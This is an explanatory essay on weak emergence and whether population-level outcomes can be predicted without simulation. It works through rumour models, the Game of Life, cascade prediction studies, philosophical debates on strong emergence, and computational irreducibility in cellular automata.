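# Weak emergence and whether macro outcomes can be predicted without simulation

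## Agent rules, aggregate outcomes and kinds of prediction

Weak emergence is a concept from the philosophy of science and the study of complex systems. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) gave this name to features of a whole system that follow from the behaviour of its parts but that one can derive only by simulating the system. Traffic jams, rumours and market crashes are possible everyday examples. The concept raises the practical question of whether someone who knows how each member of a population behaves can work out what the population will do without simulating it step by step.

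Opinions differ on whether simulation is necessary. Silverman, Gostoli and colleagues (2020), in *Situating Agent-Based Modelling in Population Health Research*, hold that it is essential to the study of complex systems, and they count public health among these. Mathematicians, however, have worked out some population-level results on paper. Comparing these positions requires knowing what the forecaster wants to predict and what counts as a simulation.

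### Agents, rules and runs

An agent is any unit that acts on what it perceives, such as a driver, a firm or a computer program. Its agent rule specifies what it does, given what it perceives and remembers. A macro outcome is a property of the whole population, such as the share of agents that adopt a behaviour.

An agent's rule can be very short. In Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), an agent acts once a certain number or proportion of the others have acted. Other rules are long and hard to write down. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) contrasts the usual economic models, whose agents follow thresholds, rules of thumb or policies trained on numbers, with a newer design in which agents also keep a memory in ordinary language.

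An agent-based model is a computer model that gives each agent a rule and computes how the agents interact, step by step. *Agent-based Modelling* (Gallagher and Bryson, 2017) describes the method as a way to examine large-scale effects of small-scale behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) distinguishes it from equation-based simulation, in which general equations govern the whole system, as when a meteorologist treats a storm as a fluid. An agent-based model has no such global equations. The method is increasingly used, and *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) reviews its applications in fields including financial markets, labour and public policy.

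A simulation run starts from an initial state, applies the rule to every agent whose turn it is, records the new state and repeats. If the rule involves chance, the run also uses a sequence of random draws, and a different sequence produces a different history. Bedau counts the starting state, the random draws and anything that enters from outside as "external conditions". Together, the rule and these conditions determine every later state, from which the modeller can calculate the macro outcome. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the forecast.

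An analytic derivation reaches the macro outcome by reasoning about the rule, usually with mathematics. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (Duan and Ganesh, 2020) gives a good example. One agent in a population of n knows a rumour. At each step, some agent that is still spreading it contacts a member of the population at random. If that member has not heard the rumour, it starts spreading it too. If it has, the attempt fails, and an agent stops spreading for good after k failed attempts. Eventually nobody is spreading the rumour, and the macro outcome is y, the share of the population that has never heard it.

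Two observations give the answer. Every agent that hears the rumour accounts for one successful contact, the one that informed it, and later for k failed ones. (The originator needs no informing, a difference of one contact that does not matter in a large population.) The total number of contacts is therefore about (k + 1)(1 − y)n. Each contact lands on a random member, so the chance that a given agent escapes all of them is about e raised to the power −(k + 1)(1 − y). That chance must equal y itself, which gives the equation

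(k + 1)(1 − y) = −ln y.

For k = 1 the solution below 1 is about 0.203, so roughly a fifth of the population never hears the rumour. The share is 6% for k = 2 and 2% for k = 3. The argument here is slightly simplified, because it treats the total number of contacts as fixed when that total depends on how the contacts fall. Duan and Ganesh justify this by proving that the random variation becomes negligible, relative to n, as the population grows.

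### Cellular automata and the Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates by the same rule from its own state and its neighbours' states. John von Neumann devised the first one in the mid-twentieth century, while looking for a machine that could copy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces the idea with a row of students. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of their two neighbours is wearing one now. If only a student in the middle wears a hat at first, the hats form a pattern of nested triangles over successive classes, which few people would guess from the rule.

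The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway invented and which Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, made famous. It uses an unlimited checkerboard on which every cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rules are:

- A living cell with two or three living neighbours survives.
- A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies.
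- A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive.

All cells update at the same moment. Three living cells in a row form a pattern that Conway called a blinker. Here X marks a living cell:

```
step 0      step 1      step 2

. . .       . X .       . . .
X X X       . X .       X X X
. . .       . X .       . . .
```

At step 0 the middle cell has two living neighbours and survives. The two end cells have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle touch all three living cells, so both come alive, and no other dead cell touches more than two. The row is therefore vertical at step 1. By the same reasoning, it is horizontal again at step 2. Since step 2 is identical to step 0, the pattern must alternate for ever. One million is even, so we can tell that the row will be horizontal at step one million without working through the steps in between.

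A five-cell pattern can be much harder to predict. When Gardner first described the game, Conway had followed one called the R pentomino for 460 steps without learning whether it would settle down. Computer runs later showed that it does so after 1,103 steps, having sent out six small travelling patterns. Bedau wrote that there was no simple way to answer the question and that, as far as anyone knew, the only option was to run the game.

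### Why single agents are a poor guide

Interaction matters because it makes one agent's behaviour depend on another's. How much this can change the aggregate outcome is easier to see by starting with agents that behave independently. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents independently fails at a task with probability 3%. The average number of failures is 300. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17. The count will almost always fall between 250 and 350.

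If all 10,000 agents instead rely on one component that breaks with probability 3%, and nothing else causes failure, the average number of failures is still 300. But either all the agents fail or none do, so the standard deviation is about 1,700. Someone who tested the agents one at a time, on separate occasions, would measure a 3% failure rate in both populations and could not tell them apart.

Much weaker ties also increase the spread. If the failures of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, the standard deviation rises from 17 to about 171.

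Agents that respond to one another become dependent even without a shared component. Suppose 100 agents follow Granovetter's kind of rule, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 acts unprompted, which sets off the agent with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have acted. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only the first agent acts, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Anyone with the sorted list of thresholds can find the gap where the chain stops without running a simulation, but the average alone would be useless for predicting the outcome.

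### What a forecaster may ask

The question "Will it be predictable?" is too vague to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts predictions made with simulations into point predictions (such as where a planet will be on a given date), predictions about the tendencies of a whole system, and predictions of a range. A finer division is useful for populations of agents. Each kind of question below has an example in which agents decide whether to pass on a message.

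- The exact state at a date: which agents will have the message at noon on Friday? In the rumour model this depends on every random contact up to then, so the forecaster needs the draws as well as the rule.
- One aggregate number: what share of the population never gets the message? With k = 1 it is 20.3% in a large population. *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (2025) contains theorems about another such number, the largest share of agents that are spreading the rumour at any one time. With k = 1 it comes to 1 − ln 2, or about 31%.
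- A probability distribution: how likely is it that more than a quarter of 1,000 agents miss the message? For k = 1, as Duan and Ganesh report, an earlier theorem shows that the outcomes scatter around the limiting share in a normal, bell-shaped curve when the population is large. They left the case of larger k open.
- The long-run regime: does the message die out, or does it circulate for ever? If agents give up after k failures and never start again, it has to die out. If they forget the message and can hear it afresh, it may not.
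- The location of a tipping point, a value at which a small change produces a very different macro outcome: how many contacts must agents have before a message from a few of them can reach a large part of the network? For threshold rules on random networks, *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes a window with two edges. With too few contacts per agent the network is in fragments. With too many, a handful of early senders is too small a part of anyone's circle to reach the threshold. For networks with few short loops, a calculation locates both edges.
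- A worst-case bound: what is the largest number of contacts that the rumour can cause, however they fall? With 10,000 agents and k = 1 it is 19,999, by the same count of successes and failures as before. No assumption about chance enters into it.
- The direction in which an intervention pushes: if agents become more persistent, do more of them hear the message? In the rumour model they do, since y falls whenever k rises. A planner could rely on the direction without trusting the exact figures.

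Research on real cascades, in which people pass content from one to another online, shows how much the choice among these questions matters. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied photos that Facebook users reshared. They considered estimating a cascade's final size from its first few reshares a badly posed task, because almost all cascades stay small. So they asked whether a photo with five reshares would reach ten, which about half of such photos do. Their statistical model answered correctly 79.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Separately posted copies of the same photo reached very different audiences, but the researchers could predict fairly well which copy would spread furthest after seeing how each began.

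Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, attempted the harder task of predicting the size of a Twitter cascade before it started. Their best model explained less than half of the variance in size, even with an exceptionally rich record of users, content and past performance. An earlier Twitter study that they discuss explained only about a third of the variance, although its predictions were almost exactly right on average. A forecast can therefore be very accurate on average over a thousand messages but inaccurate for individual ones. Martin and colleagues complain that advocates of prediction routinely cite success on easy questions as evidence about hard ones.

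Martin and colleagues also object to "peeking", or forecasting a process after watching its early stages. Cheng and colleagues forecast this way, and a forecaster who waits for five reshares has in effect let the population carry out part of the run. Both teams obtained these figures by fitting statistical models to past behaviour, without knowing the rules users followed. Martin and colleagues also simulated a spreading process on an artificial network, where they did know the rule. For some settings, a forecaster with perfect advance knowledge of that system could do much better than any model had done on real data, but even a small error in estimating the content's quality substantially lowered the best achievable accuracy.

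### Three readings of "without simulation"

"Without simulation" can mean that the forecaster does not run the model at all and reasons from the rule to the outcome, as Duan and Ganesh do. This usually still requires some arithmetic. Their equation has no solution in elementary functions, but starting from a guess of 0.2 and substituting repeatedly gives 0.203 within three rounds. This arithmetic does not simulate any agents, and it takes the same amount of work for a million agents as for a billion.

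A looser meaning is that the forecaster performs no full-scale run. The forecaster might simulate 1,000 agents instead of ten million, or a few short stretches of a long history, and extrapolate. This would work well for the rumour, because a theorem guarantees that the share approaches a constant as the population grows. Without such a theorem, the forecaster has to make an assumption about what happens at larger sizes.

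The phrase can also mean that the forecaster uses less computation than the system does, whatever the method. Checking whether a million is even takes far less work than updating a blinker a million times. A forecaster might even simulate every agent and still meet this standard, if each real agent deliberates at length and the model replaces that deliberation with one rule that takes little computation. Conversely, a derivation that avoids simulation can take more computation than the simulation would have. Bedau mentions that an outcome might in principle be derivable without simulation, but only in vastly more steps than any human could grasp.

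Whether prediction without simulation is possible may therefore depend on both the question asked and how the phrase is interpreted. In the rumour model with k = 1, an equation gives the share of agents that never hear the rumour, but not which agents they are. That depends on the individual contacts, and whether any method could identify those agents with less computation than replaying the contacts is a separate question.

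## Weak and strong emergence

Between 1997 and 2008, Bedau defined weak emergence in three ways. Other philosophers use the term differently, and some of them also defend strong emergence, in which a whole has properties that even a perfect simulation of its parts would not produce.

### Bedau's three definitions

Bedau's 1997 definition applies to a system's macrostates, such as having stopped growing. A macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the external conditions and the system's microdynamic, the rule that updates its parts, but only by simulation. If a shorter derivation exists, the macrostate is not weakly emergent, even if nobody has found that derivation. An imaginary calculator of enormous speed would still have to go through every step to derive a weakly emergent macrostate.

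The second version, in Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003), keeps the phrase "only by simulation" and contrasts simulation with a "short-cut" derivation, such as a formula that directly gives the state at any time.

The third version replaces derivation with explanation. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) holds that the parts explain a weakly emergent property, but only in an incompressible way. The explanation has to follow the causes from one local interaction to the next, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web". Bedau connects this idea with Stephen Wolfram's thesis that some computations have no shortcut.

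The 2003 paper also places weak emergence between two other kinds. A property is nominally emergent if it is of a kind that the parts cannot have. Being a circle is nominally emergent, for example, because no single point can be a circle. The shape is easy to infer from the fact that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre, and Bedau calls properties that can be inferred this easily "resultant". Strong emergence requires the whole to have causal powers that do not reduce to those of its parts. A property cannot be both weakly and strongly emergent, because the parts fully account for a weakly emergent property.

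### Other meanings of the same words

In a 2006 essay, David Chalmers defined weak and strong emergence by what one could expect or deduce. Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) defines them by causal powers, the contributions a feature can make to bringing about effects. Lohse's *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (2025) uses the terms to separate temporary from permanent limits on knowledge.

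| | Weak emergence | Strong emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Bedau | The property follows from the micro facts, but only by simulation | The property has causal powers that do not reduce to those of the parts |
| Chalmers | The property is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts | Nobody could deduce the property from truths about the parts, even in principle |
| Wilson | The property has some but not all of the causal powers of its physical base | The property has at least one causal power that its base lacks |
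| Lohse | Better knowledge or methods could overcome any difficulty in predicting the property from the parts | The way the world is makes such prediction impossible |

These definitions sort the same cases differently. In the rumour model, about a fifth of the population never hears the rumour. Chalmers would call that share weakly emergent if it is surprising, but Bedau would call it resultant because an equation gives it. Wilson argues that an ordinary object, such as a thrown rock, is Weakly emergent because it lacks some of the quantum details of its parts and so has fewer powers than they have together. The rock's path would fail Bedau's test, however, because a simple formula gives it.

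Lohse has to make a special category, "moderately weak", for Bedau's examples. They would need to be simulated even if we knew everything about their parts, but they add nothing fundamentally new to the world.

### A heap, a glider and the R pentomino

The weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains. This weight is not even nominally emergent, because a single grain has weight too. The sum may be very long, but its steps do not represent changes in the heap over time, so calculating it is not a simulation in Bedau's sense.

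A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five living cells that moves:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. X . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . X .    X . X .    . . X .    . X . .    . . X .
X X X .    . X X .    X . X .    . . X X    . . . X
. . . .    . X . .    . X X .    . X X .    . X X X
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell lower and one cell to the right. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so every further group of four steps must have the same effect. A million steps contain 250,000 such groups, so the glider will be 250,000 cells lower and 250,000 cells to the right, provided it meets nothing on the way. Its position is not weakly emergent, because it can be calculated without simulating all million steps.

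The R pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life, is Bedau's standard example of weak emergence. It settles at step 1,103, and apart from the gliders that have flown off, what remains fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau classes the end of its growth as weakly emergent because nobody knows how to derive it without running the game. But the definition requires that no such derivation exist, even one that nobody has thought of. Bedau concedes that there may be no proof that a short-cut is impossible and relies on empirical support instead, so the classification is plausible but unproved.

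The difficulty of predicting a pattern's growth comes from the update rule as much as from the pattern. Bedau compares Life with a rule called Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any of its neighbours is alive, and no cell ever dies. After t steps, a single living cell has become a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells. An R pentomino also grows for ever under this rule, which is clear without simulating it.

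### Where simulation ends and derivation begins

The glider and the R pentomino are more alike than this classification suggests. In both cases we run Life until we recognise what we see, which takes four steps for the glider and 1,103 for the R pentomino, and then work out the later steps by reasoning. Even showing that a blinker alternates for ever takes reasoning, because no simulation runs for ever. Someone who wants to know what the R pentomino looks like at step one million has to simulate only the first 1,103 steps.

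The definition is therefore only as clear as the boundary between simulation and other kinds of derivation. Berenstain reports in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the philosopher Alan Baker takes simulation here to mean applying the update rule one time step after another. But it is unclear how complete the simulation has to be. Life's grid is infinite, so nobody updates every cell, and any sensible program skips the empty regions. In real systems, even the choice of parts is open, since a model of a market could follow investors or the neurons in their brains.

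Weak emergence could require only that simulation be an unavoidable part of the derivation. The R pentomino would then still count as weakly emergent, but the glider might too, since its first four steps also have to be simulated. Bedau's answer is better. He holds that properties can be derived without simulation to different degrees, and that any sharp line is somewhat arbitrary. A forecaster could measure the degree by dividing the number of steps to simulate by the number of steps to predict. For a forecast of step one million, the ratio is four in a million for the glider and about one in a thousand for the R pentomino. Nobody knows how to predict the R pentomino's state at step 1,000 without simulating it.

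Any single pattern also has a trivial shortcut, since a program can store the answer, such as 1,103, and print it. Requiring a derivation is therefore meaningful only when one method must work for many starting patterns.

Bedau requires a derivation to start from the micro facts alone, which excludes stored and observed results. An outcome can therefore be weakly emergent and still easy to forecast once somebody has run enough similar cases. In 3-3 Life, a variant of the Game of Life, birth and survival both require exactly three living neighbours, and Bedau reports that every starting pattern quickly collapses into a small, stable collection. Someone who has learned this from experiments can predict that a new pattern will not grow for ever, without running it. Bedau still classes the absence of growth as weakly emergent because nobody has derived the general law from the rule.

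### Should noise count?

In another variant, 2-2 Life, birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours. Almost any starting pattern grows into a chaotic, spreading mixture of living and dead cells, which Bedau calls "random slime". The exact arrangement at a given step can be found only by simulation, so it is weakly emergent. Berenstain objects that a definition of emergence should not cover mere disorder, which needs no explanation.

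Berenstain's remedy is to require that the macrostate also be algorithmically compressible. This means that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell. A grid of 144 squares with only 28 black ones meets this condition because most of its squares are white, which allows a shorter description, but a completely random grid does not. Compressibility is independent of underivability because it concerns only the outcome, while underivability concerns how the outcome follows from the starting state.

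Requiring compressibility excludes less than it seems to. Berenstain measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. One of Bedau's slimes starts from 30 living cells inside a 10-by-10 square, which can be recorded in 100 bits. After 50 steps the slime can cover an area of up to 110 by 110 cells. A short program containing the rule, the starting square and the number 50 will reproduce it exactly, so even the slime is highly compressible. Noise fails the test only if the starting pattern was large and random.

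Berenstain also borrows a requirement called projectibility from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. A projectible pattern continues to hold beyond the cases already observed. Projectibility comes closer to identifying what noise lacks, and forecasters need patterns that have it.

### A fact about the world or about the knower

Wilson has objected that Bedau's notion of weak emergence is merely epistemic. The need for a simulation might limit what we can find out even if the macrostate is nothing more than an arrangement of cells. Berenstain answers with Baker's comparison to irrational numbers. An irrational number is usually defined as one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but this is a fact about the number, not about anyone's skill at arithmetic. Berenstain argues more generally that a mathematical limit on every possible knower reflects how things are.

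This answers half of the objection, because whether a short-cut exists does not depend on who is looking for it. But this does not show that the macrostate is something over and above the cells, which Wilson requires for metaphysical emergence. Bedau himself holds that weakly emergent things reduce to their parts, both in what they are and in what they cause. The objective absence of a short-cut is still enough to make simulation necessary for predicting the macrostate.

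Bedau makes a stronger claim about some cases, where he regards the regularity as real large-scale structure. A "glider gun" in Life sends out evenly spaced gliders because of how it is built, and many different arrangements of cells are glider guns. Similarly, if a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, there will be a jam whichever cars they are. A forecaster can use such regularities without knowing the details. By contrast, if a messy pattern in Life happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders, the only explanation is the history of the individual cells, and a small change might have prevented it.

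### Kim's argument against higher-level causes

The belief that wholes have powers of their own is older than Bedau's work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Samuel Alexander suggested in 1920 that life is a new quality with "special laws of behavior" that cannot be explained. C. D. Broad developed this British school's view most fully in 1925. The modeller Joshua Epstein criticized strong emergence as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap", and Bedau found it "uncomfortably like magic".

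The best-known argument against it is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass of water, and that the thirst depends on a state of the brain. Wilson sets out the argument as six premises that cannot all be true, and pairs each with the people who reject it:

1. Dependence: the thirst depends on a physical state that exists at the same time. Substance dualists, who think that mind and matter are separate substances, deny this.
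2. Reality: the thirst and the brain state are both real. Eliminativists deny that the thirst is.
3. Efficacy: the thirst has effects. Epiphenomenalists deny this.
4. Distinctness: the thirst and the brain state are two different things. Reductive physicalists, including Kim, say that they are one.
5. Physical causal closure: every physical effect has a sufficient cause that is purely physical. Strong emergentists deny this.
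6. No overdetermination: an effect does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in special cases such as two rocks that hit a window together. Weak emergentists, in Wilson's sense, deny that this holds in general.

By the fifth premise, the arm's movement already has a sufficient physical cause. If the thirst is real, effective and distinct from that cause, the movement has two causes, which the sixth premise rules out. Kim concludes that the thirst is the brain state.

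A strong emergentist who gives up the fifth premise has to explain where the extra power comes from. Wilson suggests a new fundamental interaction that appears only in sufficiently complex systems. This proposal has a precedent in physics, where the weak nuclear interaction was posited after beta decay, a form of radioactivity, seemed to violate conservation laws. Similar violations elsewhere could in principle be evidence of strong emergence. Wilson finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems without minds, but defends a strongly emergent form of free will.

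Wilson's weak emergentist keeps the fifth premise. On this view, all the powers of the thirst are also powers of the brain state, so the two causes do not act separately the way two rocks do. The thirst is still distinct from the brain state because it has fewer powers. If a different brain state had produced the same thirst, the person would still have reached for the glass.

Bedau similarly replies that an ocean wave can move a grain of sand even though it consists only of water molecules. The wave and the molecules are not competing causes, because the wave's action consists of the molecules' combined action. In the Game of Life, one glider gun makes a particular cell in its line of fire repeatedly live for four steps and then stay dead for 42, while every cell follows the rule. The causation is not circular, because the gun acts on the cell's later states.

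Weak emergence makes forecasting laborious. Under strong emergence, a crowd would have powers that did not come from its members, so a simulation of the members would leave those powers out, and its forecasts could be wrong however long it ran. An agent-based model cannot contain strong emergence, because everything in it follows from the agent rules and the external conditions. The question of strong emergence therefore arises only for the real population that the model represents.

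### Are social systems strongly emergent?

Lohse examines and rejects three arguments that social systems are unpredictable in principle. Two concern forecasts of events. The first comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that an organisation responds to events through internal structures built up by its own past decisions. On this view, the same tax reform can affect two firms differently, and no outsider can know enough about their structures to predict how.

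Researchers can study an organisation by interviewing its staff and reading its files. Luhmann's defender can reply that nobody can inspect the members' minds, but Lohse responds that social scientists do not need to. They make rough forecasts from observed behaviour, social roles and typical patterns in organisations. This is a good answer to the claim that organisations are wholly unpredictable. It depends, as Lohse acknowledges, on accepting rough forecasts as sufficient, and it gives no reason to expect detailed ones.

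The second argument is based on chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow rapidly. In November 1989, an improvised answer at a press conference led to the opening of the Berlin Wall, which nobody had forecast a month earlier. Lohse objects that a dramatic story is not evidence of chaos in the mathematical sense. Demonstrating chaos would require a suitable model and good data, and researchers dispute the evidence even for stock markets.

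The definitions of Bedau, Chalmers and Wilson support a simpler objection. A chaotic system is deterministic, so its exact starting state fixes everything that follows. Our inability to measure that state would not give society any new causal power or stop someone who knew the state from deducing the outcome.

Lohse also defends simulation as a way of predicting. Bedau had remarked that some people would not call it prediction if one has to watch the outcome develop step by step. But a computer can run a model of a neighbourhood much faster than the residents move house. If the model is right, its user knows the result in advance, which is what most people want from a forecast.

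### The halting problem

Another argument for strong emergence uses the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Conway showed that Life is Turing-complete, or able to carry out any computation, because streams of gliders can serve as signals and other patterns as logic gates. Bedau points out that no algorithm can therefore tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise. Life might then seem strongly emergent, if strong emergence means that nobody could deduce an outcome even in principle.

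The conclusion does not follow, because Turing's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all patterns. We can still establish what some particular patterns do, and we know, for example, that the R pentomino settles. The state of any finite pattern at any given step also follows from the rule, and we can always find it by simulation.

The hardest cases are patterns that never stabilise. For any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list, some of these patterns cannot be proved from those axioms never to stabilise. No finite simulation proves it either, so these cases fall outside Bedau's main definition of weak emergence, which assumes a simulation that ends. They are still not strongly emergent in Bedau's or Wilson's sense, since every cell obeys the same rule throughout and nothing acquires a new power. Only a definition based on what finite proofs can establish would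 include them, and it would also include unprovable truths of arithmetic.

Thomas Schmickl claimed in 2022 that the Game of Life shows strong emergence because models built up from the rule for single cells failed to predict its large-scale behaviour. But those models were approximations. Running the rule itself produces the behaviour, so the behaviour follows from the rule, and the models failed because they left out something important.

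Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine whether any given pattern will ever settle. But anyone can find out how many cells of a finite pattern will be alive at step 5,000 by simulating at most 5,000 steps.

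## Computational irreducibility and proven limits on shortcuts

Simulating 5,000 steps of the Game of Life always gives the state at step 5,000, but there may be a faster way to find it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its result with substantially less computation than running it. He argues that such processes are common in computers and in nature. If he is right, no future mathematical discovery will remove the need to simulate them.

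### Wolfram's thesis

Wolfram developed the idea by experimenting with the simplest cellular automata, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 and sorted them into four classes. Class one rules end in a uniform state, class two rules end in simple repetition, class three rules produce patterns that look random, and class four rules mix randomness with regularity (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022, *Setting the Demons Loose*).

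Wolfram claims that predicting an automaton in class three or four takes as many steps of computation as the automaton itself goes through. The claim rests on a conjecture that almost every process that does not settle down or repeat is Turing-complete. Such a system could imitate any computer used to predict it, so in general no computer should be able to predict it in fewer steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram neither proves the claim formally nor explains exactly what counts as "as many steps".

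### Rule 90 and Rule 30

The students who wear a hat when exactly one of their neighbours wore one last time are following Rule 90. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, a cell's new value is the sum of its two neighbours' values, with 2 replaced by 0. Pascal's triangle is built in almost the same way, since each number in it is the sum of the two above. Starting from one black cell, Rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black:

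```
step 0          1                     X
step 1        1   1                 X . X
step 2      1   2   1             X . . . X
step 3    1   3   3   1         X . X . X . X
step 4  1   4   6   4   1     X . . . . . . . X
```

The numbers in the triangle are the binomial coefficients, and a nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas shows which of them are odd. The entry in row t at position k is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every place where the binary form of k has a 1. The number of black cells at step t is therefore 2 raised to the number of 1s in the binary form of t. One million has seven 1s in binary, so step one million has 2⁷ = 128 black cells, in a row about two million cells wide. Getting this answer by simulation would take about a trillion cell updates.

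The shortcut also works for other starting rows. Because Rule 90 only adds cell values, the colour of any cell at step one million depends on whether the number of black cells among 128 particular starting cells is odd or even. Yet Tabatabaei Ghomi lists Rule 90 in class three, whose rules supposedly have no shortcut. A random-looking pattern is therefore poor evidence of irreducibility.

Rule 30 differs from Rule 90 in one respect. Its new value is the sum of the left neighbour's value and a second number, again with 2 replaced by 0. The second number is 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, or if both are. This "or" is not addition, so the Pascal's triangle argument fails. Starting from one black cell, the column below that cell looks like a series of coin tosses. In 2019, Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions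 about this column:

- Does it ever start to repeat?
- Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to n?

The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black cells and never settle into repetition. This supports a forecast that about half of the next billion will be black, but the forecast is unproven. The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but even a positive answer would leave room for a large shortcut. Ordinary simulation takes about n² cell updates to reach step n, so a method whose work grew in proportion to n would take a million times less work at step one million.

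Mathematicians have made some progress on the first question. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Running the rule sideways shows that two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left, so if both repeated, the pattern to their left would have to repeat too. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever settles permanently on one colour, from any finite starting set of black cells. This can happen under Rule 90, where starting with two black cells, one on each side of a white cell, keeps that cell white forever. Condrey's result does not exclude a column that repeats with a period of two or more, so the first prize question was still open in September 2026.

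Other parts of the Rule 30 pattern have formulas. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) sorts the cells into diagonals parallel to the pattern's right-hand edge. The eighth diagonal repeats every 32 steps, and three tests on binary digits give any cell in it without simulating the earlier rows. This does not solve the centre column, because the column crosses into a new diagonal at every step and each diagonal needs its own formula, which may take a lot of work to find.

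### Defining irreducibility

A precise definition of computational irreducibility has to say what counts as a shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the example of a bacterium whose descendants all divide once per generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, which is over a million for n = 20. Doubling the total each generation takes only 20 steps, and calculating 2²⁰ by repeated squaring takes even fewer. Doubling is a large shortcut even though it goes through every generation, so irreducibility cannot simply mean that no formula exists.

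Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a stricter definition, which Zwirn explains in *Explaining Emergence* (2023). Let f(n) be the state of a system at step n. The system is irreducible if every program that finds f(n) must produce n intermediate results, each of which a very short calculation can turn into the corresponding state. "Very short" means roughly no longer than the average time per step taken by the fastest program that lists every state from f(1) to f(n). It follows that no program can find f(n) faster than that listing program.

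This definition allows for trivial differences between programs, which Wolfram's wording did not. But it is very hard to apply because it requires proving something about every possible program. Zwirn acknowledges that nobody has shown that it holds for Rule 110, one of the main candidates. Another candidate is Langton's ant, a simple automaton that wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps and then, as far as anyone has seen, repeats a 104-step movement forever.

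### A shortcut for the Game of Life

Even a Turing-complete automaton can allow very large shortcuts from some starting patterns. HashLife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, finds them in the Game of Life by never doing the same calculation twice.

In Life, a change can spread by at most one cell per step, so the contents of an 8-by-8 square determine what its central 4-by-4 square will contain two steps later. HashLife calculates this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same arrangement appears again anywhere on the grid. It then combines these results to find the centre of a 16-by-16 square four steps later, and stores that too. Each doubling of the square's side doubles the number of steps that one lookup covers. For a square with sides of about four million cells, one lookup covers about a million steps.

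A glider gun contains only a few kinds of square, which recur constantly, so HashLife can follow it for far longer than ordinary simulation could. In a chaotic pattern, almost every square is new, so the stored results are rarely useful, and keeping them can make HashLife slower than ordinary simulation. Whether Life has a shortcut therefore depends on the starting pattern as well as the rule.

### P, NC and P-completeness

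Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, which makes it possible to prove results about shortcuts. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Predicting one cell of an automaton t steps ahead is normally in P, because simulating an automaton with d dimensions takes about t^(d+1) cell updates. With a separate processor for every cell, the simulation takes t rounds.

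The class NC contains the problems for which parallel computing helps much more. The number of rounds needed to solve them grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size, provided the number of processors can grow as a power of that size. For example, processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Ignoring constant factors, a prediction method whose rounds grew as the square of the logarithm would need about 400 rounds for a million steps, and Rule 90 has a method this fast.

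A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore work for all of P, and P and NC would be the same class. Most computer scientists think that the two classes differ and that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, meaning that much of the work has to be done in order.

The standard P-complete problem is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its inputs. It remains P-complete without NOT gates, because one can move every negation back to the inputs. For instance, "not (a and b)" equals "(not a) or (not b)". To prove that predicting an automaton is P-complete, one therefore only needs to show how to build wires, AND gates and OR gates out of its cells.

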